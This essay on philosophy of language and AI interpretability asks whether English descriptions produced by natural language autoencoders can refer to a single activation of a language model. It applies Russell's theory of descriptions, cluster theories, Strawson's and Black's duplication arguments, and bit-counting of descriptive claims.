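# Can natural-language descriptions of neural activations refer to particular model states?

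## What it would take for words to pick out one activation

A large language model is a program that takes in a text and calculates how likely each possible continuation is. Along the way, it computes a long series of internal states, each a list of numbers. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to establish what these states contain and how they affect the result. Some recent tools take one internal state as input and produce a paragraph of English about it.

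Such a paragraph may fit thousands of states, just as the caption "dog on a beach" fits thousands of photographs. Readers tend to take the paragraph as being about the state that went into the tool, much as a caption is about the photograph above it. But if it fits many other states too, it is unclear in what sense it refers to that one. Answering this requires knowing what such a state is and when two of them count as the same.

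### Tokens, layers and vectors

A model first cuts its text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each one, the token's embedding. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) presents the rest of the computation in terms of a "residual stream". Every position in the text has its own running list of numbers, a vector, which starts out as the embedding. The model then works through a stack of layers, and each layer changes the vector by adding to it. One addition comes from the attention part of the layer, which brings in information from other positions. The other comes from the feed-forward part, which works on the position by itself. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the vector after layer ℓ as

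h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + Δ_attention + Δ_feed-forward.

After the last layer the model converts the vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary.

Imagine a toy model whose vectors hold only four numbers. At some position the vector going into a layer is (0.2, −1.0, 0.5, 0.0). Attention adds (0.3, 0.4, 0.0, −0.1) and the feed-forward part adds (0.0, 0.1, −0.2, 0.6), so the vector that leaves the layer is (0.5, −0.5, 0.3, 0.5). That last list is an activation: the vector that a model holds at one layer and one token position while it processes a text. (Some authors also use the word for a single number, the strength with which one unit responds. It always means the whole vector here.)

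Real activations are much longer. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studies Gaperon, a model with 32 layers and activation vectors of 4,096 numbers. A text of 500 tokens therefore produces 16,000 activations, one per layer and position, or about 65 million numbers. As with the toy vector, no single number means anything to a human reader.

The same model run on the same text produces the same numbers, apart from small rounding differences between machines. Chance enters only when a program draws the next token from the probabilities. In models of this kind, attention at each token uses only that token and earlier ones, so later text doesn't affect the activation at that token.

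### Labelling a part and describing a state

Researchers describe the inside of a model in words for two rather different purposes. One, which accounts for much of the work, is to label the model's parts. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) defines a neuron as one of the intermediate dimensions in a feed-forward layer. A neuron has some value for every token of every text. To label one, researchers collect text fragments on which it responds strongly and ask a language model what they have in common. Typical results are "legal clauses" or "references to the 1980s". Researchers label features in the same way. A feature is a direction in the space of activations that a separate program has learned to pick out. Such labels summarise how a standing part of the model responds over many inputs, so it would be odd to ask which moment of processing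 "legal clauses" refers to.

The other purpose is to describe one activation at one position. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, covers feature extraction and the reading of intermediate representations in separate chapters, and the methods that put an activation into words belong to the latter. The most discussed of these is the natural language autoencoder (NLA), a pair of language models. One model, the verbalizer, writes a text about an activation, and the other, the reconstructor, rebuilds the activation from that text. The question of reference does arise here, because the input is a particular vector and the output looks like a report on it.

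Still, the two purposes are easy to confuse. The phrase "legal clauses" could be a neuron's label and also appear in a verbalizer's text about one token of a contract. There, it is supposed to describe that token's activation, and the dispute is over whether it would fit ten thousand other activations just as well.

### What "a particular state" can mean

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced natural language autoencoders (NLAs) under that name in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They gave Claude Opus 4.6, a language model from Anthropic, the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model ended its second line with "rabbit". The NLA's descriptions of the activation at the newline token, before the model had written any of the second line, already mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente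 and colleagues took this as a sign that the activation represents a plan for the rhyme.

Suppose a researcher runs this prompt on Monday and again on Tuesday. On Wednesday she runs it with "saw" changed to "spotted", and the model still goes on to write "rabbit". How many states has she found at the newline in the layer she is studying?

She has found three states if a state is an *occurrence*, one event in one run of one model at one time. She has found two if a state is a *vector value*, an exact list of numbers, because Monday and Tuesday gave the same list and Wednesday's altered text gave a different one. She has found one if "state" means a *class of states* that count as alike by some standard, and the standard is that the model goes on to rhyme with "rabbit".

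The description "the state in which the model is set to end the couplet with 'rabbit'" picks out the class. It doesn't pick out Monday's vector value, because it is equally true of Wednesday's, and it doesn't pick out Monday's occurrence, because it is also true of Tuesday's and Wednesday's. A more specific description, "the activation at this layer on the newline after this exact prompt", picks out the vector value, but separating Monday's occurrence from Tuesday's requires a date or something equivalent.

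Interpretability papers rarely specify which of these they are describing, though their notation tends to imply an answer. *From Directions to Cones* (2025), for instance, indexes an activation by its text, token position and layer. With the model held fixed, those indices determine a vector value. There is no index for the run, so two occurrences of the same value get the same symbol. This is sensible for most scientific purposes, but it means that a claim in that notation to have described "this activation" is about something repeatable.

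NLAs are coarser than that. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues scale every activation to length one before the verbalizer or the reconstructor uses it. The vectors (3, 4) and (6, 8), for example, both become (0.6, 0.8). The verbalizer's input therefore represents a class of vectors, all those that point in one direction, and no text the verbalizer produces could distinguish between them. This may be harmless, but anyone who holds that an NLA text singles out one vector value has to mean a value after scaling.

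Which states belong to a class depends on the standard for counting them as alike. States can count as alike because they lie close together, share certain features or have the same effect on the output. These standards can disagree, since two vectors might lie close together yet lead to different rhymes. A claim that two descriptions concern "the same state" therefore has no definite meaning until someone specifies the standard.

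### Names, demonstratives and definite descriptions

Ordinary language has several ways to refer to one particular thing. A proper name such as "Everest" refers to one object, and speakers can use it without describing that object. Philosophers disagree about whether a name refers to its object because of descriptions that speakers have in mind or because of a history of use that goes back to an original naming. A laboratory could name Monday's newline activation "Bertha" in the same way.

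A demonstrative such as "this" or "that" gets its reference from the setting in which someone uses it, often with the help of pointing. The standard NLA set-up has something similar in the fixed prompt given to the verbalizer. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reprints this prompt, in which the words "Here is the vector:" come before a placeholder where the program inserts the activation. Only the inserted vector changes from one use to the next. This looks much like a demonstrative, although the comparison comes from the philosophy of language and the builders of NLAs do not make it.

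A definite description, such as "the highest mountain in Africa", refers to whatever meets its condition, provided exactly one thing does. An indefinite description, such as "a mountain in Africa", refers to no particular mountain. Grammar is little help in deciding which of these a verbalizer's text resembles. The text for the couplet begins with a fragment about limerick structure and a humorous punchline, and it never contains a phrase of the form "the activation that...". Anyone who treats it as a definite description has to add the "the", and with it the claim that only one thing fits.

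### Extension, contrast set and informativeness

We can at least define exactly how many activations a description fits. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) defines the *extension* of a description c, written E(c), as the set of activations of which c is true. One activation has many true descriptions, and one description is usually true of many activations. So a description that a verbalizer wrote for one activation may also be true of another that the verbalizer never received.

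Truth by itself is therefore a very weak demand. If a description is true of an activation, so is everything that follows from it, and at the bottom of that slope lie statements like "the model is processing text". Denamganaï points out that a game which rewarded any true description could be won by saying nothing. To rule this out he measures the informativeness of a description as

I(c) = −log μ(c),

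where μ(c) is the share of activations of which c is true. "The model is processing text" is true of every activation, so its μ is 1, and since log 1 = 0 its informativeness is 0.

With logarithms to base 2, the measure is in bits. Suppose one activation in 128 comes from verse and one in 1,024 comes from a passage that mentions a carrot. Then "the text is verse" scores 7 bits and "the text mentions a carrot" scores 10. If the two are independent, the scores add up, so "verse that mentions a carrot" scores 17 bits and is true of one activation in 131,072. Among a billion activations, that still leaves more than 7,600 candidates, and narrowing them to one takes about 30 bits in total.

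The measure depends on where the activations come from. In a corpus made up entirely of poems about carrots, the same description would score 0. The measure also does not account for whether the description is true of the activation being described. A self-contradictory description is true of nothing, so its μ is 0 and its score has no upper limit. Denamganaï therefore states the aim of a verbalizer as finding the most informative description among those that are true of the given activation.

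An average over a billion activations also doesn't show which ones a description fails to rule out. To know that, we need to specify the *contrast set*, the other states from which the description has to separate its target. "Verse that mentions a carrot" separates the newline activation from nearly everything in a general corpus, but not from the activation at the comma just before it, which comes from the same verse. A description that provides seventeen bits can therefore be sufficient for one contrast set and useless for another.

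The choice of contrast set also affects how labels score. *DECODE* (2026), a study of automatic labelling, scores a feature's label by how well it separates texts that activate the feature from randomly sampled texts that do not. Even a loose label should do well against random texts. If a feature responded only to indemnity clauses, the label "legal text" would get most of these comparisons right, and it would start to fail only if the other texts were also contracts. More generally, in communication games, a speaker describes a target so that a listener can find it. Denamganaï points out that coarse messages are enough in these games when the alternatives are a random mix, and that a message needs a detail only when some alternative differs from the target in that detail.

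Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran their verbalizer on the last ten tokens of various texts and found that claims which recur from token to token are more likely to be true. They advise readers of NLA texts to give these claims more weight, which is good advice for judging truth. But a claim that holds at ten neighbouring positions is true of at least those ten activations, so the claims readers have most reason to believe are poor at distinguishing an activation from its neighbours.

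### Locating, characterising and explaining

So far "describing a state" has meant several things, and a text can do one of them well and another badly. One is to *locate* a state, which means making clear which state is meant. Denamganaï took the activations for his experiments from layer 21 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, two tokens from the end of each conversation. Together with the conversation, these details determine the vector's value completely, but a reader learns nothing from them about what the vector is like.

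Locating an activation also takes little information. Thirty bits are enough to pick out one activation among a billion, while writing out one of Denamganaï's vectors, which have 3,584 numbers each, takes 57,344 bits at sixteen bits per number. A description can therefore identify the right activation in a large collection while conveying almost nothing about what it contains.

To *characterise* a state is to say what it is like, for example that it carries information about a rabbit, while to *explain* it is to say what it does in the model's computation, for example that it brings about the rhyme. The distinction matters because a model may carry information that it never uses. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) therefore counts a pattern of activations as a representation only if it correlates with some property and the model uses that information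 for its task, along with a further condition about misrepresentation. *Circuit Insights* (2025) draws a similar distinction for neurons, generating its labels with a prompt that covers both what triggers a neuron and what the neuron does once triggered.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, give the clearest statement of how different parts of a single description can do these jobs. Their invented example is a state that responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and that, according to the verbalizer, is the model deciding to soften bad news. The part about the words is enough to identify the state. The part about softening bad news is a claim about the state's role, and it could be false without making the state any harder to find. Šekrst and Geld call these the identifying and the characterizing clause. Their characterizing clause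 describes what the state does, so in the terms used here it explains. Their identifying clause locates the state by characterising it, as descriptions usually do when no address is available.

Each job also needs its own kind of test. We can test whether a text locates an activation by checking whether a person or program can use it to find the activation. Testing a characterisation requires comparing it with what the activation contains, and testing an explanation requires an intervention. Šekrst and Geld use an experiment by Lindsey and colleagues as their standard. In that experiment, Claude Haiku 3.5 was asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. When the experimenters replaced an internal feature for Texas with one for California, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. Unlike retrieving the right vector from a collection, this kind of test can show that an explanation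 is wrong.

### Three views and where they part

To refer to an activation, in the strict sense, a text must pick it out. The views below disagree about whether a text can do this by describing the activation or needs some other means. Philosophers of reference were writing about people, planets and everyday objects, so each view extends their ideas to activations.

On one view, called reference by fit, a text works like a definite description and refers to an activation if that activation alone satisfies it. A more sceptical view holds that words are never specific enough to single out one activation, and that an NLA text, like a feature label, describes a class of states rather than a particular member. A third view, called reference by link, holds that the content of the words matters much less because something else ties them to a single state: an act of pointing, an address, or the fact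 that the state caused them.

Reference by fit and reference by link differ in how much of a state the words must capture. Fit requires enough detail to rule out every other state, while a link requires hardly any. A false description that refers by fit picks out the wrong state or none, but a linked description may still refer to its target while misdescribing it. It is also disputed whether the words are about the activation or about the text the model was processing, since one could often write a good summary from the text alone. When a model reports on its own present state, no researcher chooses the vector and inserts it, so something in the model itself has to supply the fit or the link.

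## The view that a description refers to the one state that fits it

Reference by fit requires only a description that is true of one activation and of no other. The person using the description doesn't need to be directly aware of the activation. In *On Denoting*, Bertrand Russell (1905) used the centre of mass of the solar system at a given instant to show that we can know a thing purely as whatever fits a description. Astronomers can discuss that point although nobody has ever seen it. Activations seem to be similar, since a person who reads through a vector of 3,584 numbers learns almost nothing from it, and this makes reference by fit appealing.

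### What "the" requires

Russell analysed sentences containing "the" by rewriting them without it. "The author of Waverley was a man" becomes "One and only one entity wrote Waverley, and that one was a man". In symbols, "the F is G" becomes

∃x (Fx ∧ ∀y (Fy → y = x) ∧ Gx).

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates the analysis of "the F is G" into the claims that there is an F, that at most one thing is F, and that everything that is F is G. It also states the condition in terms of sets, so that "the dog barked" is true if the set of dogs has exactly one member and that member barked. For a description of activations, the relevant set is the description's extension.

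If nothing is F, or more than one thing is, every sentence of the form "the F is G" is false. "The present King of France is bald" is false because France has no king. "The son of Mr Smith is tall" would be false if Mr Smith had two sons, even if both were tall. Russell admitted that people say "the son of" a man who has several sons, but he thought "a son of" would be more correct.

On this theory, a description is connected rather loosely to its object. If someone other than Walter Scott had written *Waverley*, "the author of Waverley was a man" would have meant the same thing, but its truth would have depended on that other person, while "Scott was a man" would still have been about Scott. Russell therefore denied that Scott is a constituent of what the first sentence expresses, though he called Scott the denotation of the phrase. By this standard, a description that fits only one activation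 gives us a general claim that the activation happens to make true. Philosophers who reserve the word "reference" for a more direct connection will object to using it here. A researcher who wants to know what a state contains may not mind, since a general claim that only one state can make true still gives her information about that state.

### One plan, several activations

If someone uses the phrase "the activation that represents a plan to end the line with 'rabbit'" about the carrot couplet, Russell's analysis would require that exactly one activation represents the plan. Neither Russell nor the builders of NLAs analyse a phrase like this, so this is an application of his view.

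Even within a single run of the model, it is doubtful that exactly one activation fits the phrase. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried to change the rhyme by replacing "rabbit" with "mouse" throughout the verbalizer's text, along with related words, and then shifting the newline activation in the resulting direction. This worked only about half the time. They consider several possible reasons, including that the plan may be spread across several tokens and that it may matter most at a layer other than the one the NLA reads. If several tokens each carry the whole plan, more than one activation fits the phrase. If they carry it only jointly, no single activation represents it, and the phrase, like "the present King of France", fits nothing. More than one activation may also fit because each layer adds to the vector it receives, so whatever the newline's vector represents at one layer, it may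 well still represent at the next.

The phrase fits many activations across different runs, as the couplet's runs on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday showed. A defender of reference by fit can reply that we shouldn't expect a single clause to fit only one activation, and that we should treat the verbalizer's whole text as the description. The text for the newline is several paragraphs long and mentions nonsense verse for children, a character who steals carrots, a joke with a reveal at the end, and a newline as the latest token. Each of these details excludes some activations that the others allow.

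The verbalizer's initial training also helps the defender. Before training it to support reconstruction, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained it on summaries written by another model, which they instructed to make the last item in each summary describe the very end of the passage. A typical NLA text should therefore contain at least one claim about the token in question, as well as claims about the passage as a whole.

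### How many claims it takes

Since informativeness adds up across independent claims, we can calculate how many claims it takes to narrow a large pool to one state. Take a pool of 10¹² activations, which is what a model computes at one layer over two billion texts of 500 tokens. Singling out one member takes log₂ 10¹² ≈ 40 bits. Suppose that each claim is true of one state in eight, and so provides 3 bits. If the claims are independent, k of them are true together of one state in 8ᵏ, and the number of other states we should expect to match is

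10¹² / 8ᵏ.

With thirteen claims this is about 1.8. With fourteen it is about 0.23, so there is still roughly a one in five chance that some other state matches. With twenty it is about one in a million.

Many claims in NLA texts look much more specific than a claim that is true of one state in eight. Denamganaï counts nine claims in one of his examples, including that the user's business is trademark compliance. At 3 bits each, nine claims would leave about 7,500 other candidates in the pool. But if each were true of one state in a hundred, the nine would narrow the pool as much as the twenty looser claims. The best argument for the view is therefore that a text of ordinary length could, in principle, fit just one activation in a trillion.

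It relies heavily on the claims being independent, though. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran their verbalizer on a passage about Korean historical records, and their examples of its claims include that the content concerns the Joseon dynasty and that the text mentions a historical figure named Jungjong. The Joseon dynasty ruled Korea for some five centuries, and Jungjong was one of its kings. To use invented figures, suppose that one activation in 4,096 comes from a text on Korean history, that one in eight of those comes from a text on the Joseon dynasty, and that one in sixteen of those comes from a text that mentions Jungjong. The claims that the text is about Korean history, that it is about the Joseon dynasty, and that it mentions Jungjong then score 12, 15 and 19 bits. These add up to 46 bits, which would be enough to pick out one state in a trillion if the claims were independent.

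But any text that mentions Jungjong is already, on these assumptions, about the Joseon dynasty and about Korean history. The three claims together score only 19 bits and leave about 1.9 million candidates. The correct rule is

I(a and b) = I(a) + I(b given a),

where the last term counts only what b excludes among the states of which a is already true. Here that gives 12 + 3 + 4 = 19.

Claims in one NLA text usually concern the same passage, so we should expect them to overlap like this. If each claim after the first excluded only half of the remaining states, fourteen claims would provide 16 bits instead of 42, and reaching 40 bits would take thirty-eight claims.

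Adding claims about the topic also doesn't distinguish the target from neighbouring activations in the same passage. Twenty claims about Korean history might exclude everything in the pool except fifty activations from the same page, and a twenty-first claim of the same sort wouldn't narrow those down.

### When some of the claims are false

On Russell's analysis, a description made up of twenty claims fits only what satisfies all twenty, so one mistake stops it from fitting its target. NLA texts contain many mistakes. For example, the text for the couplet gives "rabbit" as the last word before the newline, which is false as a claim about the poem, because the line ended in "grab it". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that claims about a passage's theme are true more often than claims about specific details. This is a difficulty for reference by fit, because the specific details rule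 out most of the other states.

John Searle later proposed a more forgiving theory of proper names, in which speakers associate a name with a cluster of descriptions and the name refers to whoever fits enough of them. If historians discovered that some of what people believe about Aristotle is false, "Aristotle" could still refer to him. The descriptions also don't each have to be unique to the name's bearer. *Searle on Analyticity, Necessity, and Proper Names* gives the example of being a philosopher, which is true of Aristotle and many other people.

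Searle's theory was about names, but we can treat the claims in an NLA text as a cluster and ask how many more states fit the text if only most of the claims must be true. The table uses the same pool of 10¹² activations and twenty independent claims, each true of one state in eight.

| Claims that a state must satisfy | Other states expected to qualify |
|---|---|
| all 20 | 0.0000009 |
| at least 18 | 0.008 |
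| at least 17 | 0.35 |
| at least 16 | 10 |
| at least 15 | 240 |
| at least 11, a bare majority | 6.6 million |

So the text can contain two or three errors in twenty claims and still single out one state, but not four. With fourteen claims, there is hardly any room for error. If one of them may be false, the expected number of other states that fit rises from 0.23 to about 22. A cluster theory makes reference by fit less fragile only where the description is more specific than it has to be. It isn't enough for most of a text to be true, since such a text could still fit millions of states.

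In a variant of this view, the text refers to the state that satisfies more claims than any other. This removes the need for a fixed threshold, but the results are similar. If the target satisfies seventeen of the twenty claims, probably no other state in the pool satisfies as many. If it satisfies only fifteen, a couple of hundred others probably satisfy at least as many.

### More vectors than texts, more texts than activations

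Reference by fit also requires a different text for each state. We can calculate whether there are enough texts without testing any verbalizer.

Denamganaï's activations come from a model in the Qwen2.5 family. Each vector has 57,344 bits, so there are 2⁵⁷³⁴⁴ possible patterns. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) lists a vocabulary of 151,643 regular tokens, plus 22 control tokens that make no practical difference. Each token therefore provides at most log₂ 151,643 ≈ 17.2 bits. NLA texts have fewer than 500 tokens, so each text provides at most about 8,600 bits.

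There are therefore about 2⁴⁸⁷⁰⁰ possible vectors for every possible text, so nearly all vectors have no text of their own. Scaling the vectors to length one hardly changes this, because it removes only one of 3,584 degrees of freedom. To give each vector its own text, we would need texts of about 3,300 tokens, almost all of which would be gibberish.

This is not fatal, because Russell's condition concerns how many things *are* F, and a vector that no model ever computes is not an occurrence of anything. Such a vector no more prevents a description from referring to its target than the brothers an only son might have had prevent "the son of Mr Smith" from referring to him. There are also far more texts than activations that will ever occur. Three tokens allow more combinations than there are activations in a pool of 10¹², and six would be enough to give a different label to every activation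 of a model that computed a trillion per second for ten billion years. English is much more restricted than arbitrary strings of tokens, but even if grammar and good sense left only two options for each token, 500 tokens would allow 2⁵⁰⁰ texts.

The counting argument is stronger if a "state" is a vector value, because a list of numbers exists, in whatever sense numbers exist, whether or not a model ever produces it. An enormous number of lists differ from the target only in a final digit, and no English description would exclude them all. A defender can answer that we should count only the values that some run has produced. That's a reasonable answer, but the description then has to be unique only among those values, and we need to ask when such a restriction is legitimate.

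### Unique among which states?

Most everyday descriptions fit more than one thing in the world. Someone who says that the cat is on the mat knows that there are other cats. *Russell's theory of descriptions* defends Russell by saying that the speaker means exactly one cat in a domain that the context indicates, such as the room. "Everyone has now arrived" works the same way, since listeners don't take it to be about the whole human race. Philosophers call this quantifier domain restriction. They disagree over whether the restriction is part of the sentence's literal meaning or only part of what the speaker gets across, but either way it lets "the cat" pick out one cat when many others exist.

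Dale and Reiter (1994), in *Computational Interpretations of the Gricean Maxims in the Generation of Referring Expressions*, turned a similar idea into a procedure for computer programs that have to produce phrases like "the black dog". They begin with the things to which the hearer is currently attending. Everything in that group apart from the intended object is the contrast set. A distinguishing description has to meet two conditions:

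- every property it mentions is true of the intended object;
- for every member of the contrast set, at least one of those properties is false.

If the target is a small black dog and the contrast set contains a large white dog and a small black cat, "the black dog" is enough to identify the target. "Black" rules out the white dog, and "dog" rules out the cat. "The small dog" would also work.

Dale and Reiter dealt only with physical objects, but their procedure applies easily to activations and makes the task much easier. One of Denamganaï's tests is to pick out an activation from those of forty conversations, which takes 5.3 bits of information. Three independent claims, each true of one state in eight, would leave about 0.08 other candidates on average.

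A verbalizer can't follow this procedure, however, because it receives only the target. Dale and Reiter's program also requires the contrast set, so that it can check which members each property excludes. As Denamganaï points out, the verbalizer's training doesn't directly reward exclusion either, because the reward depends only on how closely the reconstructor rebuilds one activation from the text. Some exclusion still arises as a by-product, because one text can't lead to accurate reconstructions of two activations that lie far apart, and the verbalizer is therefore rewarded for describing them differently. But one text can work quite well for two neighbouring activations, so the reward for distinguishing them is weak.

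Dale and Reiter add that the hearer must know, or easily see, that the description fits the target and nothing else. In an example they borrow, a passenger on a bus tells a stranger to get off one stop before she does. Only one stop fits, but the stranger can't tell which. Readers of NLA texts similarly can't look over forty vectors and see which one represents a plan to rhyme with "rabbit". On Russell's theory, the passenger's words still denote a particular stop, even though they fail to communicate which one it is.

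It is unclear whether fitting only one state in a contrast set is enough for reference, because the result depends on which other states are in the set. If a pool contains the couplet's newline activation and thirty-nine activations from conversations about tax, "the activation that comes from verse" fits only the newline activation. If we add an activation from a sonnet, the description fits two, although neither its words nor the newline activation has changed. This is not in itself an objection, since "the dog" also fails to pick out one dog once a second enters the room. But when people talk, their shared attention usually settles the domain before anyone utters the phrase. An NLA text has no domain until someone supplies one.

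If we can choose the domain after reading the text, uniqueness is too easy to achieve. Any true claim about the target becomes unique to it once we exclude everything else the claim fits. In the extreme case, the domain contains only the activation that the researcher inserted, so even "the model is processing text" fits exactly one thing. This is reference by link, because the researcher singles out the activation by inserting it and the words contribute nothing.

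So the domain has to be settled independently of the description, and it must not already single out the target. It could be all the activations at this layer during this conversation, or all the activations that an auditor has collected. If a description fits only one activation in such a domain, it refers as well as "the cat" does, and it seems unreasonable to demand more. In a domain drawn from one conversation, though, the claims that distinguish one activation from the others are mostly those about the current token and what is likely to come next.

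### Two states that fit equally well

Suppose that two activations in the domain represent the plan to rhyme with "rabbit", one at the newline and one at the comma before it. On Russell's analysis, "the activation that represents the plan is at the newline" is then false. "The activation that represents the plan is not at the newline" is also false if it means that exactly one activation represents the plan and it is somewhere else. It is true only if it means that it is not the case that exactly one activation represents the plan and is at the newline. This analysis is consistent, but if a researcher discovered the second activation, every colleague's statement about "the" activation would be false, even those that were accurate about the first.

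If a description fits two states, adding detail can make it fit only one. This works whenever the states differ in a way that words can describe, so it fails for exact duplicates, such as the states produced by running the same prompt twice.

Another remedy is to use a superlative. "The highest mountain in Africa" can't fit two mountains unless they are exactly the same height. We can use a superlative for activations too, because the reconstructor turns any text into a vector, and we can let the text refer to the activation whose direction is closest to that vector's. Denamganaï uses this kind of closeness to score texts against activations, and he notes that ties don't occur. But if closeness is all that matters, a pancake recipe also refers to an activation, since some activation in the domain must be closest to the recipe's vector. Requiring the closest activation to lie within some maximum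 distance would exclude the recipe, but it would also bring back the original difficulty in another form, since we would then have to decide how much closer the best candidate must be than the second best.

In his paper, Russell rejects a third response, made by Gottlob Frege, whose theory of meaning he was criticising. Frege stipulated something for failed descriptions to denote, so if a man has many sons, "his only son" denotes the class of all of them. Russell called this "plainly artificial", which is true for sons but less so for activations, because a researcher may be content to learn what a whole class of states has in common. But anyone who accepts this response concedes that the description refers to the class and not to either of its members.

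## The view that words can describe only kinds of state

The sceptical view starts from how general terms work. "Verse" is true of anything that meets a certain condition, and so is "mentions a carrot". Together, the terms are true only of things that meet both conditions, but those things still form a set. The sceptic argues that however many terms we add, we only ever state a condition, which applies to whatever meets it.

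A sceptic can accept the arithmetic that narrows a trillion states to one and still say that a single match would be a fact about the pool of states, since the words would mean the same if five states matched or none did. A defender of reference by fit can agree, because that view requires only that exactly one state match. So the sceptic needs a reason to doubt that general words will leave only one.

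### Strawson's duplicates

The philosopher P. F. Strawson gave such a reason in *Individuals* (1959), where he asks how a listener can tell which thing a speaker is talking about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peter Frederick Strawson* presents two cases, in which the listener either perceives the thing or knows it as whatever fits some description. The second case leads to what Bayne (2005), in *Strawson and the "Space" of Sound*, calls the problem of duplication, which is that any description of a thing that might not have existed could fit two or more things.

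*Transcendental response* (2022), a lecture handout on Strawson, uses the composer Mahler as an example. Suppose someone knows him only as the author of the Sixth Symphony, the husband of Alma Mahler and an Austrian composer who died in 1911. Another man somewhere else, perhaps on Jupiter, might fit the same descriptions. Adding more detail doesn't help distinguish the two, because the other man could fit that too. Calling Mahler the author of "that music now playing" does help, because it connects him to something the speaker can hear.

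Strawson was therefore no sceptic about singular reference. He thought that descriptions succeed because they relate their object, in the end, to something the speaker can perceive. "The king who came to the throne in 1603" works because we can count back from the present year. A sceptic about activations takes over the problem but not the solution, on the grounds that a verbalizer's text contains no such anchor. (Strawson himself was writing about people and physical objects.)

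On Russell's analysis, a merely possible duplicate doesn't stop a description from fitting exactly one thing, and neither does a vector that no model ever computes. But we may still be unable to know that only one thing fits. Bayne reports Strawson's view of phrases like "the first dog born at sea", which are meant to fit exactly one thing but contain no name or demonstrative. On this view, speakers who had no way of relating the dog to their own surroundings could rely only on general probability in thinking that the phrase applied to anything. They could add details to make a second match less likely, but each detail would also make it more likely that nothing matched.

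Both points apply to NLA texts. The calculation that twenty independent claims leave a one-in-a-million chance of another match relies on general probability. Because NLA texts contain many false claims, a longer text is also more likely to rule out the state it is meant to describe.

### Two spheres and two runs

Black's *The Identity of Indiscernibles* (1952) describes a case in which the duplicate exists from the start. The paper is a dialogue about the principle that no two things can share all their properties. One speaker argues against it by imagining a universe that contains only two iron spheres, exactly alike in size, temperature, colour and every other quality. Their relations don't distinguish them either, since each is the same distance from a sphere just like itself.

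When the other speaker starts to talk about one of the spheres, the first interrupts to ask, "Which one do you want me to consider?" The other has no way to answer. Thinking hard about "one of them" doesn't pick one out, just as nobody can name a spider in a garden without first catching it or describing it uniquely. A traveller who entered the universe could call the sphere on his left "Castor", but his arrival would give the spheres new relations, so this would be a different universe from the one under discussion.

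The couplet's runs on Monday and Tuesday are a good parallel to Black's example. They gave the same list of numbers at the newline, so whatever is true of the contents of one activation is true of the other. A verbalizer receives only the vector, so its input is the same both times and nothing in its text can depend on the day. If it chooses its words partly at random, the two texts may differ, but the difference carries no information about which run produced the vector. These duplicates actually exist, and anyone can make another by running the prompt again, so the objection that only actual things count doesn't apply to them.

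The parallel is imperfect because the two runs, unlike the spheres, have surroundings. One took place on Monday, perhaps on a different machine. "Monday's activation" separates them only by relating the event to a calendar that speakers share, the kind of anchor Strawson had in mind. A purely general description such as "the run that took place while it was raining" could in principle separate them without an anchor, but it may have rained on both days, and a verbalizer could not infer the weather from the vector.

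The argument is damaging if "a particular state" means a single occurrence of an activation. A text that describes only what an activation is like fits every occurrence with the same vector value. If nobody has repeated the prompt, the text might fit only one occurrence, but it would fit another as soon as somebody ran the prompt again.

If "a particular state" means a vector value, duplication doesn't stop a description from picking out one state. The same list of numbers occurred on Monday and Tuesday, so there is no second list that the text could describe. Calosi and Varzi's *Back to Black* continues Black's dialogue with a defender of the principle who claims that the universe contains one sphere in two places. His opponent objects that he can't distinguish this from a universe with one sphere in one place. It is strange to count iron spheres this way, but we do count vector values this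 way, since one value can occur any number of times.

General terms can even single out a vector value, for example by listing all 3,584 numbers. A paragraph of English can't do the same because it is too coarse, not because of duplicates. The sceptic may respond that a vector value is itself a kind, because many occurrences can share it. That is true, but it makes the sceptical view much less striking, since words could describe "only kinds" and still describe a kind that only one list of numbers fits.

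The argument also leaves classes of states standing, since a class is what the sceptic thinks a description gives us anyway.

A description that fits only one kind of state can still refer to a single occurrence if the domain is restricted. Suppose a researcher is looking only at Monday's run, and the activation at the newline in a given layer is the only one of its kind in that run. A text that fits this activation and no other in the run then picks out a single occurrence. Strawson allowed that context is often enough for practical purposes. Restricting the domain to one run also doesn't make the task trivial, because a run contains thousands of activations and the text must still distinguish one from the rest.

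This reply works, but the researcher has to specify the run by its date or a log entry. The domain therefore connects the description to one particular run, and the description picks out the state within it. If the domain is an archive containing both runs, the text again fits two occurrences, and adding detail about their contents won't distinguish them.

### How a feature gets its label

Much of interpretability research is compatible with the sceptic's view, because it aims to describe classes of state. Feature labels are the main example. The features usually come from a sparse autoencoder, a small network that converts an activation into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. The network then rebuilds the activation by adding up fixed directions, one for each nonzero number. Each position in the list is a feature, and the number there is how strongly the feature responds.

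The standard way to label a feature, or a neuron, has five steps:

1. Run the model on a large collection of texts and record how strongly the feature responds at each token.
2. Keep the passages that contain the strongest responses.
3. Show these passages to a language model and ask it for a phrase that covers what they have in common.
4. Give the phrase and some further passages to a model that hasn't seen the responses, and ask it to predict the response at each token.
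5. Compare the predictions with the real responses. The closer they are, the higher the phrase scores.

The third step discards whatever is unique to one passage. A label for twenty passages should describe only what all twenty share. A phrase that identified one of them would be a bad label because it would predict nothing about the other nineteen.

Hernandez and colleagues did something similar for image models in 2022 with a method named MILAN. It searched for the phrase that carried the most information about the image regions that activate a neuron, which counted against phrases that suit almost any image. A year later, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4 to label all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older language model, and introduced the scoring by prediction. The scores were generally very low. Less than one per cent of the neurons scored at least 0.8 out of 1. Feldhus and Kopf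 put the number at 1,000, and a later audit put it at about 1,700.

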